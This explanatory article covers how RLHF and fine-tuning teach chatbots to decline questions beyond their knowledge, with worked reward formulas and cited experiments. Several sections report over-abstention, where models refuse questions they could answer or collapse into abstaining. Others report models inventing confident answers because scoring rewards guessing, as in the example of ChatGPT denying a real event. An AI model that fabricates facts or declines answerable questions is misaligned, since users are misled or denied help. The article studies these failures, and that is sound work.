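# How reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a chatbot to decline questions beyond its knowledge

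## What counts as an out-of-scope question, and how is a chatbot trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score derived from human judgements, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RLHF mainly to make chatbots follow instructions and behave helpfully. It can also teach a chatbot to decline questions beyond its knowledge, although nobody gives the model a list of what it knows. A language model "knows" a fact only in the sense that it can answer questions about it correctly.

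On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If someone asks about the capture, a chatbot whose model was trained on text ending in September 2024 may invent an account of the raid, with a plausible motive and place, deny that the capture took place, or abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Inventions and false denials are both hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements presented as fact, so only abstaining is safe for a model with no information about 2026. *Wired* magazine tried such a question on ChatGPT within hours of the raid and got a denial that began "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

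Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. The underlying model had probably not changed, so CJR attributes the first reply to a failure to start a search. Search can supply a missing fact only if the system first detects that the fact is missing. The same problem arises when a model has no search tool and must answer from what it learned in training.

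### Kinds of out-of-scope question

An out-of-scope question is one whose answer the model could not have learned.

| Kind | Example | Why the training text holds no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Later event | Who won an election held after the model's cutoff? | Its authors wrote before the vote |
| Obscure fact | What was the title of a little-known researcher's dissertation? | It mentions the fact rarely or never |
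| Private fact | What did my neighbour eat this morning? | Nobody published it |
| Live data | What is the temperature in Quito now? | The value changes by the hour |
| Invented person | Where did a made-up composer study? | There is no fact to record |

Questions about later events are harder to spot than the table suggests. A question about who leads a country looks the same before and after an election, and the model's answer may be out of date. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, puts such cases in a category called "Stale". In one of its question sets, a question counts as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the most recent cutoff among the models.

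The boundary between facts a model knows and facts it doesn't is gradual. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model might well have seen such a date once, on a web page, without retaining it. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. They draw on a statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a large sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

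When a question rests on a false premise, such as an invented person, correcting the premise is better than just saying "I don't know." OpenAI's (2022) launch post for ChatGPT gives the example of a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote that Columbus had come and was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. But the Maduro denial has the same form as the Columbus correction. A model that has learned to reject surprising premises will be right about Columbus and wrong about a surprising event after its cutoff, and it may have little basis for distinguishing the two cases from the wording alone.

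### Abstention and safety refusal

Chatbots also decline requests that they could fulfil. A model may have accurate information on how to make a poison and still refuse to give it because its developer has judged the request harmful. This is a safety refusal, and it may open with the same words as an abstention ("I can't help with that").

Research papers do not always distinguish declining for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer but separates the reasons for it. It gives each question x and candidate answer y three scores between 0 and 1: a(x) for whether the question has an answer, c(x, y) for the model's confidence in its answer, and h(x, y) for how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system declines outright if any score is 0 and answers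 in full if all are 1. For other values, the designer decides how to combine the scores. Abstention in the narrower sense, declining for lack of knowledge, depends on a and c, while safety refusal depends on h. Kirichenko and colleagues make much the same distinction and exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright from their test.

To tell an abstention from a safety refusal, we can imagine adding the missing fact to the model's training text, which should eliminate only the abstention. Some questions give the model both reasons to decline. For example, it probably doesn't know a stranger's home address, and a privacy rule would require it to withhold the address even if it did.

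### Pretraining and the knowledge cutoff

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the total of −log p. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, and one given a probability of one hundredth adds 4.6. Training stores facts in the parameters because they improve the predictions. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Ecuador predicts sentences about Ecuador better.

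Developers have to stop collecting training text at some point, and they state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the text covers little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, which was released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both in June 2026.

Stated cutoff dates are approximate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its web crawl ended in May 2026, after the stated cutoff, and that the company collected some data as late as August. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee", partly because a developer may date only the pretraining text and leave out human feedback gathered later. They asked a version of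 GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Even so, its first reply did not reflect everything it could produce.

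### Why a pretrained model does not abstain

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert prompts one with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as an article might.

A language model also responds to a question by predicting a likely continuation. In quizzes, encyclopedias and interviews, an answer usually follows a question, and people who don't know the answer mostly write nothing. The most likely continuation of a question about somebody's birthday is therefore a date. If the training text has not established which date, the model spreads its probability over many dates, and the program that runs it picks one. The reader sees a specific day and month, with no sign that the model also gave probability to others.

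Kalai and colleagues proved that good prediction brings such errors with it. They imagine a sorting task: a program receives statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half of them random plausible errors, and must label each as valid or not. Any base model can do the sorting, if we let it accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then show that

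rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, here the gap between the model and its training distribution in the total probability each gives to the accepted statements. For birthdays that never appear in the text, sorting is close to a coin toss, so the first term is close to 1. The second is tiny, since each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. After ordinary pretraining, they argue, δ is small as well.

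The theorem does not make hallucination unavoidable for language models in general, because a program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. But such a program predicts ordinary text very badly, so pretraining would never produce it. Later training, which has a different objective, can make a model give that answer somewhat more often. When Wen and colleagues surveyed the field, they found no research on whether changes to pretraining itself could help.

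### From base model to chatbot

The launch post for ChatGPT sets out the three steps that became the standard recipe.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but now it learns to predict the answers in the examples. Afterwards it responds to a question as an assistant would, whereas the base model might have continued with more questions. The next section explains why this step alone teaches a model little about where its knowledge ends.

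The second step builds a reward model. Trainers ranked several alternative replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict such preferences. In the standard form, which Lambert gives, the reward model assigns each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

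If answers A and B have equal scores, each should win half of their comparisons. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of them, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The result is an automatic substitute for the human judges that can rate answers none of them saw.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

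average of r(x, y) − β × D

where D measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities have moved from those of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

Current training keeps these ideas and adds other sources of reward. Lambert reports that much of the feedback now comes from AI models acting as judges, and that automatic checkers score work a program can verify, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass tests. Anthropic (2026) also mentions an automated system that graded Claude's work during some training exercises.

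### The implicit knowledge boundary

Every model has a knowledge boundary, which separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines this boundary in two ways, both of which depend on how a question is worded. A fact lies within the model's parameters if at least one wording gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold. It lies within the boundary that an outsider can observe if every wording in a test set does so. Any measured boundary is an approximation, since nobody can try all possible wordings. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT reports that the chatbot could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly after a slight rephrasing.

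The boundary of a model's knowledge is implicit when it shows only in the model's behaviour and no file or list records it. Even locating this boundary is a research problem. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, built a program that learns by reinforcement to generate questions on either side of it. They name hallucination as the main obstacle, because a model may answer a question it cannot handle as readily as one it can.

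Developers also can't tell from the training data which questions a model can answer. GPT-6 Astra learned from more than ten trillion tokens of text. The model may not retain a fact that appears in that text, and it may work out an answer that the text never states. A list compiled by testing the model would cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, and developers would have to redo it for the next model.

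Developers want the model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, but they do not know what it knows. The model may hallucinate when it should decline, or decline questions it could have answered, which is known as over-abstention. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 launch post that reinforcement learning then had "no source of truth", and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Example answers also misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what the person writing the example knows.

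## Why do human-written answers fail to teach a model where its knowledge ends?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk that correct example answers can teach a model to hallucinate. According to The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained model as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads facts from the graph and puts them into words. Suppose a trainer writes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The fact is already in the graph, so the model learns only to answer questions with the facts it has.

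Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a Star Wars character, and gives the correct answer, "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the graph holds no such fact. Training still pushes the model to produce a film title, which teaches it to answer without a stored fact. Conversely, a trainer who has never heard of the film may write "I don't know". If the model does have the fact, this example teaches it to withhold a fact it has. The trainer cannot see which facts the model has, and so cannot tell whether an example will teach it to guess or to withhold.

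### The arithmetic of imitation

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, −log p for each token of the human-written answer. For example, the training questions might ask for the birthdays of people about whom the model has no information, with the correct date, treated here as one token, as each answer. On new questions of this kind, the model minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of 5.9 per answer. Moving half of that probability to "I don't know" would make every date half as likely and raise the loss to 6.6. The model with the lowest loss therefore never abstains, even though its guesses are wrong 364 times in 365.

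Adding some "I don't know" answers helps only if they are for questions that the model can't answer. If trainers answer "I don't know" to 5% of birthday questions because they can't find the date, a model that imitates them as well as possible will do the same for about 5% of unfamiliar birthdays and make up dates for the other 95%.

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made the general point before ChatGPT existed. ("Behavior cloning" is another name for learning from demonstrations.) If the demonstrator has some information h that the model lacks, the model can only average over the values that h might take:

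P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all h

where x is what the demonstrator says or does. Drawing x from this average is equivalent to drawing a guess at h and then acting as if the guess were an observation. In the birthday example, h is the true date, so the model picks a date and states it as confidently as a trainer who had looked it up. Gao adds that the failure is silent, since nothing in the output marks the guess.

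The model still has some information about its own uncertainty. Schulman said on the podcast Talk RL that next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated, so a token given 80% is right about 80% of the time. Example answers don't teach the model to put this information into words, though they can teach it to abstain on a kind of question it can recognise from the wording. Schulman said that OpenAI's instruction-following model had learned in training to disclaim knowledge of current events, but he expected it to have a hard time with questions at the edge of its knowledge.

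### Known and unknown answers

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explains Schulman's argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He distinguishes requests to work on a text the user supplies (such as summarizing it), requests for something creative (such as a story), and requests for knowledge (such as "What are common causes of flu"). The argument applies only to requests for knowledge, because a summary can draw on the supplied text and a story need not be true.

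When a trainer writes an answer to a factual question, the model may or may not already know that answer. If it does, the example strengthens the right behaviour. If it doesn't, the model may simply memorize the question and answer, which is harmless but of little use because users will ask other questions. Or it may generalize, as developers want fine-tuning to do, and learn to make things up. Goldberg argues that developers can't remove these examples because they don't know which answers the model lacks.

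He concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and invented ones will mostly score badly. He says the argument "provably holds" but gives no proof. The argument also assumes that models generalize from unfamiliar examples instead of just memorizing them, and that assumption needs testing.

The argument also applies when the example answers come from another model. In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning freely available models on the output of OpenAI's models. Goldberg points out that the two models probably have different knowledge, so the fine-tuned model learns to give answers it has no basis for, and to abstain when it has a fact that OpenAI's model lacked. Schulman likewise predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often.

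The three difficulties that OpenAI listed in its launch post for ChatGPT are connected. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it could avoid both misleading example answers and indiscriminate caution. But this works only if the scores depend on whether the answers are true, and OpenAI had no source of truth to base them on.

### Does learning unfamiliar facts cause hallucinations?

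Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took short factual questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?", and collected 170 answers to each from the pretrained model. They used ten prompts per question, and for each prompt they generated one answer from the model's most likely tokens and 16 more with some randomness. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

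They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples and tested it on questions about other people and places. The table gives the percentage of test questions it answered correctly, first at its best point in training and then after 50 passes through the examples.

| Before fine-tuning, the model's top answer to the training questions was | All test questions | Test questions it had always got right |
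|---|---|---|
| Right with every prompt | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Right with some prompts | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Never right, but some random draws were | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Never right, nor was any random draw | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the harm came late. At the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed set and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and a model trained only on unknown facts now failed on 44% of the questions that it had always got right before. Across all the mixtures, a straight-line formula fitted the results well:

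accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set thus cost about 0.8 percentage points. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning unknown answers to questions like "Where is X located?" lowered accuracy on questions like "Who founded Y?", though by less than half as much.

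These numbers help answer an objection that a reader named KastanDay raised under Goldberg's essay. KastanDay wrote that Schulman's picture fits fine-tuning that leaves the stored facts alone, for instance by adjusting only the last few layers of the network. If training changes every parameter, it can add the Han Solo film to the graph, just as pretraining would have done. Another reader agreed that such training makes "Solo" a more likely answer, which is what the developer wants. That is true for this example, but when Gekhman and colleagues changed every parameter, their models eventually learned the new facts and got worse at other questions as they did so. The comparison with pretraining isn't reassuring either, because Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining also produces hallucinations.

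But the drop in accuracy may reflect damage to stored facts rather than a learned habit of inventing answers, because it occurred on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares these explanations and finds that a main cause is interference between facts with overlapping representations in the network. When a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The mistakes did not appear when the new place was named with a code, Loc_fcfb42, even with many new facts. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have developed in both cases. The damage also shrank when training penalized changes to the model's existing output probabilities, which let it learn the new facts and keep the old ones.

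Interference may therefore explain much of what Gekhman and colleagues measured. Schulman's prediction, however, concerns questions to which the model never had an answer.

### What a model does when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that prediction on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They used quiz questions from a collection called TriviaQA and measured how unfamiliar each one was by drawing 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. Then they fine-tuned three copies of the model on different sets of example answers:

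- One copy saw the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it gave more and more wrong answers as unfamiliarity rose.
- Another saw correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It increasingly abstained as unfamiliarity rose.
- The last saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but without regard to familiarity. Its rate of abstention did not depend on how unfamiliar the question was.

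All three copies answered most familiar questions the way their examples had taught them. The comparison between the last two matters most for Schulman's argument, because they were trained on equally many abstentions. They differed because of how well those abstentions matched the gaps in the model's knowledge, and a trainer who can't see those gaps will write examples closer to the last set.

Kang and colleagues explain the results with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". A model can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar examples, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers tend to look like. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples, as with the 365 dates. They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly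 between B and C, the model favoured B and C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was. It still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

Models trained with reinforcement learning also fell back on a default response to unfamiliar questions, and the scoring determined what that response was. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a guess could score higher but not lower. When abstaining lost no points, it abstained. So reinforcement learning alone does not prevent a model from inventing answers, and a badly chosen reward can teach it to invent them, just as badly matched examples do.

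Both experiments used models from 2023 and short answers, and each model learned a single task. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that also found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, both with long answers and with the mixed instructions that developers use to train chatbots. The contrast between the two methods is not simple, however, since another reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning alone than after RLHF.

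### Fitting the answers to the model

Goldberg assumes that developers don't know what the model knows. They have no complete list of its knowledge, but they can test it on the questions in their training set, as Gekhman and Kang did, and change the examples to fit the results. His conclusion that supervised fine-tuning can't teach a model where its knowledge ends is therefore too strong.

The simplest change is to leave out the examples the model gets wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model's best accuracy barely changed, and long training no longer did much damage. They report that Meta's developers also matched Llama 3's instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. *Stick to What You Know* describes a 2025 method that instead first teaches the model the relevant facts through further pretraining. Neither change gives the model any examples of abstaining.

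Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, keep the failed questions and use them to teach abstention. Their method has four steps:

1. Put every training question to the pretrained model once.
2. Compare its answers with the answer key, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Rewrite the examples. In the simplest variant, "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question that the model got wrong. In the main version, the correct answer stays, followed by a question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
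4. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten examples with the usual loss.

The main version still trains the model to state facts it lacks, but also trains it to add a warning. Another variant needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the variant computes the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten that gave a particular answer. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers are identical, to 2.3, when all ten differ. The variant labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure".

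Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models declined 96% to 99% of questions about made-up concepts, which were not in the training set. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined at most 21%, even with a prompt that allowed them to. So learned abstention can carry over to questions that nobody labelled. The gains on real questions were less consistent. The largest model became much better on MMLU at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at this on one set of unfamiliar topics.

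The method also loses some correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried the "I don't know" variant on a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. Without it, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36% of all questions. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%, so most of the abstentions replaced errors, but correct answers also fell by almost 7 percentage points. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites bigger drops in accuracy from labels of this kind, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

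### Why the labels go stale

Zhu and colleagues trace this over-abstention to two faults in the labels. One is that similar questions can get opposite labels. The model may answer one question correctly and narrowly miss another with almost the same internal representation. If it can't distinguish the two, it may learn to abstain on both.

The other fault is that the labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which questions it can answer. Even without teaching new facts, practice at answering helps the model produce facts that it could previously produce only some of the time. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, accuracy on such half-known facts was 70% after training on other half-known facts and 60% after training on well-known ones. The model may therefore fail a question in the first test but become able to answer it midway through training.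 The label is still "I don't know", so from then on the example teaches the model to withhold a fact that it knows, which is the other mistake Schulman describes.

To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. Among the MMLU questions where the model had originally given the right answer a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. A small rise doesn't turn an unknown answer into a known one, so the share of labels that became false must be lower, but the model's knowledge boundary clearly moved.

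To fix this, they first run a trial round of fine-tuning. They discard the failed questions on which the model improved. Of the remaining failed questions, they label as "I don't know" only those where the model's answers were least certain. The model then less often declined questions it could have answered, but the labels were still assigned before the final round of training.

Longer answers are even harder to label. A model may know where a scientist worked but not when she was born, so an example biography matched to the model's knowledge would have to include the first fact and omit the second. Kang and colleagues note that collecting such answers is expensive. Reinforcement learning avoids that expense because it scores whatever the model writes at any stage of training.

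But the scores usually come from a reward model, which has its own knowledge boundary. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and found that it scored unfamiliar answers far too high. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Where Llama lacked knowledge, its answers were mostly false and earned low scores, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores. In biographies, 47% of the stated facts were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

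## How can rewards teach a model to decline questions about events after its cutoff?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain because a scoring scheme can make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose a scheme gives c points for a right answer, a points for abstaining and w points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p × c + (1 − p) × w on average, while abstaining always earns a. Answering therefore pays when

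p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold. Its numerator is the reward for abstaining minus the reward for a wrong answer, and its denominator is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong answer.

| Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| +2 | 0 | −3 | 0.6 |
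| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an abstention scores the same as an error, the threshold is zero, and the best policy is always to guess. Kang and colleagues used the two schemes that start with +2. Because their thresholds differ, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions under one scheme and guessed under the other.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. Most popular tests count an abstention as an error. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy is applying a threshold of zero and would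 pick o4-mini.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule gives the model a reason to abstain but no knowledge of p.

Stating the scoring scheme in the prompt works poorly compared with training with it, at least for small models. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models that abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but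 at 0.75 and 0.9 these models scored worse than a program that always abstains.

### What a preference score measures

In RLHF, c, a and w come from the reward model and are not set directly. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), which depends only on the gap between the reward model's two scores. If that probability is P, the gap is log(P/(1 − P)). To fit the scores, training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the recorded comparisons, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

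The formula gives the threshold that a group of raters would produce. Suppose they prefer a right answer to an abstention 95% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 75% of the time because they miss some errors. Then c − a is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, and a − w is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1, so the threshold is 1.1/(1.1 + 2.9), or about 0.27. If the raters checked every fact and preferred abstentions to wrong answers 95% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.5. If they chose the confident wrong answer more often than the abstention, a would fall below w, and answering would earn a model more reward than abstaining even when it was sure to be wrong.

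The scores measure how consistently people prefer one answer to another, which may have little to do with how harmful an error is. Raters might reject a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose equally often. Schulman made a similar complaint about OpenAI's reward model in his 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he said it predicts which of two answers people will think is better but gives no effective signal of how much better. He also said raters sometimes lack the information to verify a statement, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

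### How far training moves the model

The chatbot does not simply maximize its score, because RLHF subtracts the penalty β × D for drifting from the model it started as. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the replies that the new model writes. Rafailov and colleagues give the best solution to this trade-off, which other researchers had derived before them:

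new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward, so a reply that starts out very rare becomes common only if its factor is very large.

Take rewards of +1, 0 and −1, with β = 0.25. The factors are exp(4) = 54.6 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and exp(−4) = 0.018 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model starts by abstaining 2% of the time on every question. Where its only alternative is a wrong answer, the new abstention rate is

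0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.018) = 53%

Where the alternative is a right answer, the rate is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 54.6) = 0.04%

So with the same rewards and the same initial abstention rate, the model learns to abstain often on one question and almost never on another. But if it initially abstains only 0.01% of the time, the rate reaches just 0.5%, even on questions where every other response is wrong.

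Most questions lie between these extremes, since the model's answer may or may not be right. If training can change only whether the model answers, not which answer it gives, the formula uses the average reward for answering. At p = 0.5, answering and abstaining earn the same reward, so the abstention rate stays at 2%. At p = 0.25, it rises to 13%, and it exceeds 50% only when p is below about 1.4%. A model that initially abstained 30% of the time would abstain more often than not whenever p was below 39%. The threshold of 0.5 therefore marks where abstention starts to rise above its initial rate, which may be far from the point where the model abstains more often than it answers.

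### Why abstention must be seeded

In theory, a weaker penalty for drifting would help. With β = 0.1, the model that initially abstains 0.01% of the time would end up abstaining 69% of the time where every alternative is wrong. But the formula describes only the end point of training. Reinforcement learning works by scoring replies the model writes. If the model writes eight replies per question and abstains 0.01% of the time, only about one question in 1,250 will produce an abstention to reward, compared with about one in seven if it abstains 2% of the time.

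Goldberg saw this problem in 2023. He suggested that developers first use supervised training to get the model to give some "I don't know" answers, then continue with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, Schulman divided the work in the same way, with example answers teaching the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning teaching it when to do so.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested the effect of seeding on a model with 2 billion parameters, using open-ended mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to write "I Don't Know" unless it was certain, but it wrote this only 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning alone, the rate was 0.0%. They also seeded two copies before reinforcement learning, one with examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and the other with examples in which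 the answer was "I don't know" wherever the original model had failed.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Random seeds first | 35% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
| Seeds matched to the model's failures first | 21% | 34% | 44% | 39% |

A more generous reward can't explain the difference, because the seeded copies lost 0.5 points for each abstention, while the unseeded model lost only 0.25. Seeding made abstention possible but not selective. The seeded copies gave fewer right answers, and the answers they did give were less reliable than the unseeded model's. Jha and colleagues suspect that the seeds contained too many abstentions and suggest a share of 10% to 30%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0% and 39% is large.

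Similar results come from other tasks. *Mem-π* (2026) describes a memory module that either gives an AI agent advice or abstains. When the module's abstention rate started at about 50%, it settled within about 100 training steps. When the rate started near zero, it rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the other run. In *RULE* (2025), which trains models to refuse questions about material they are meant to forget, leaving out the supervised stage made the results significantly worse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions as seeds, so that the model does not start with a bias towards answering or abstaining.

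The reinforcement stage can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards such as +1, 0 and −1 can make a model's behaviour collapse into abstaining.

### From single questions to a boundary

So far the argument covers only questions that appear in training. For a chatbot to also decline questions that no one scored, training has to change something that those questions share with the scored ones.

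Terven and colleagues use a form of training that compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. PPO estimates the figure it compares against differently, but the principle is the same. Suppose a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes eight replies to a question about the birth year of an obscure composer, giving six wrong years and abstaining twice. Each abstention scores 0.86 above the average of the other seven replies, and each wrong year scores 0.29 below the average of its other seven. Training therefore makes abstentions more likely and wrong years less likely. On a question about the capital of Ecuador, the model might give seven right answers and abstain once. That abstention scores 1 point below the average of the other replies, so training makes it less likely.

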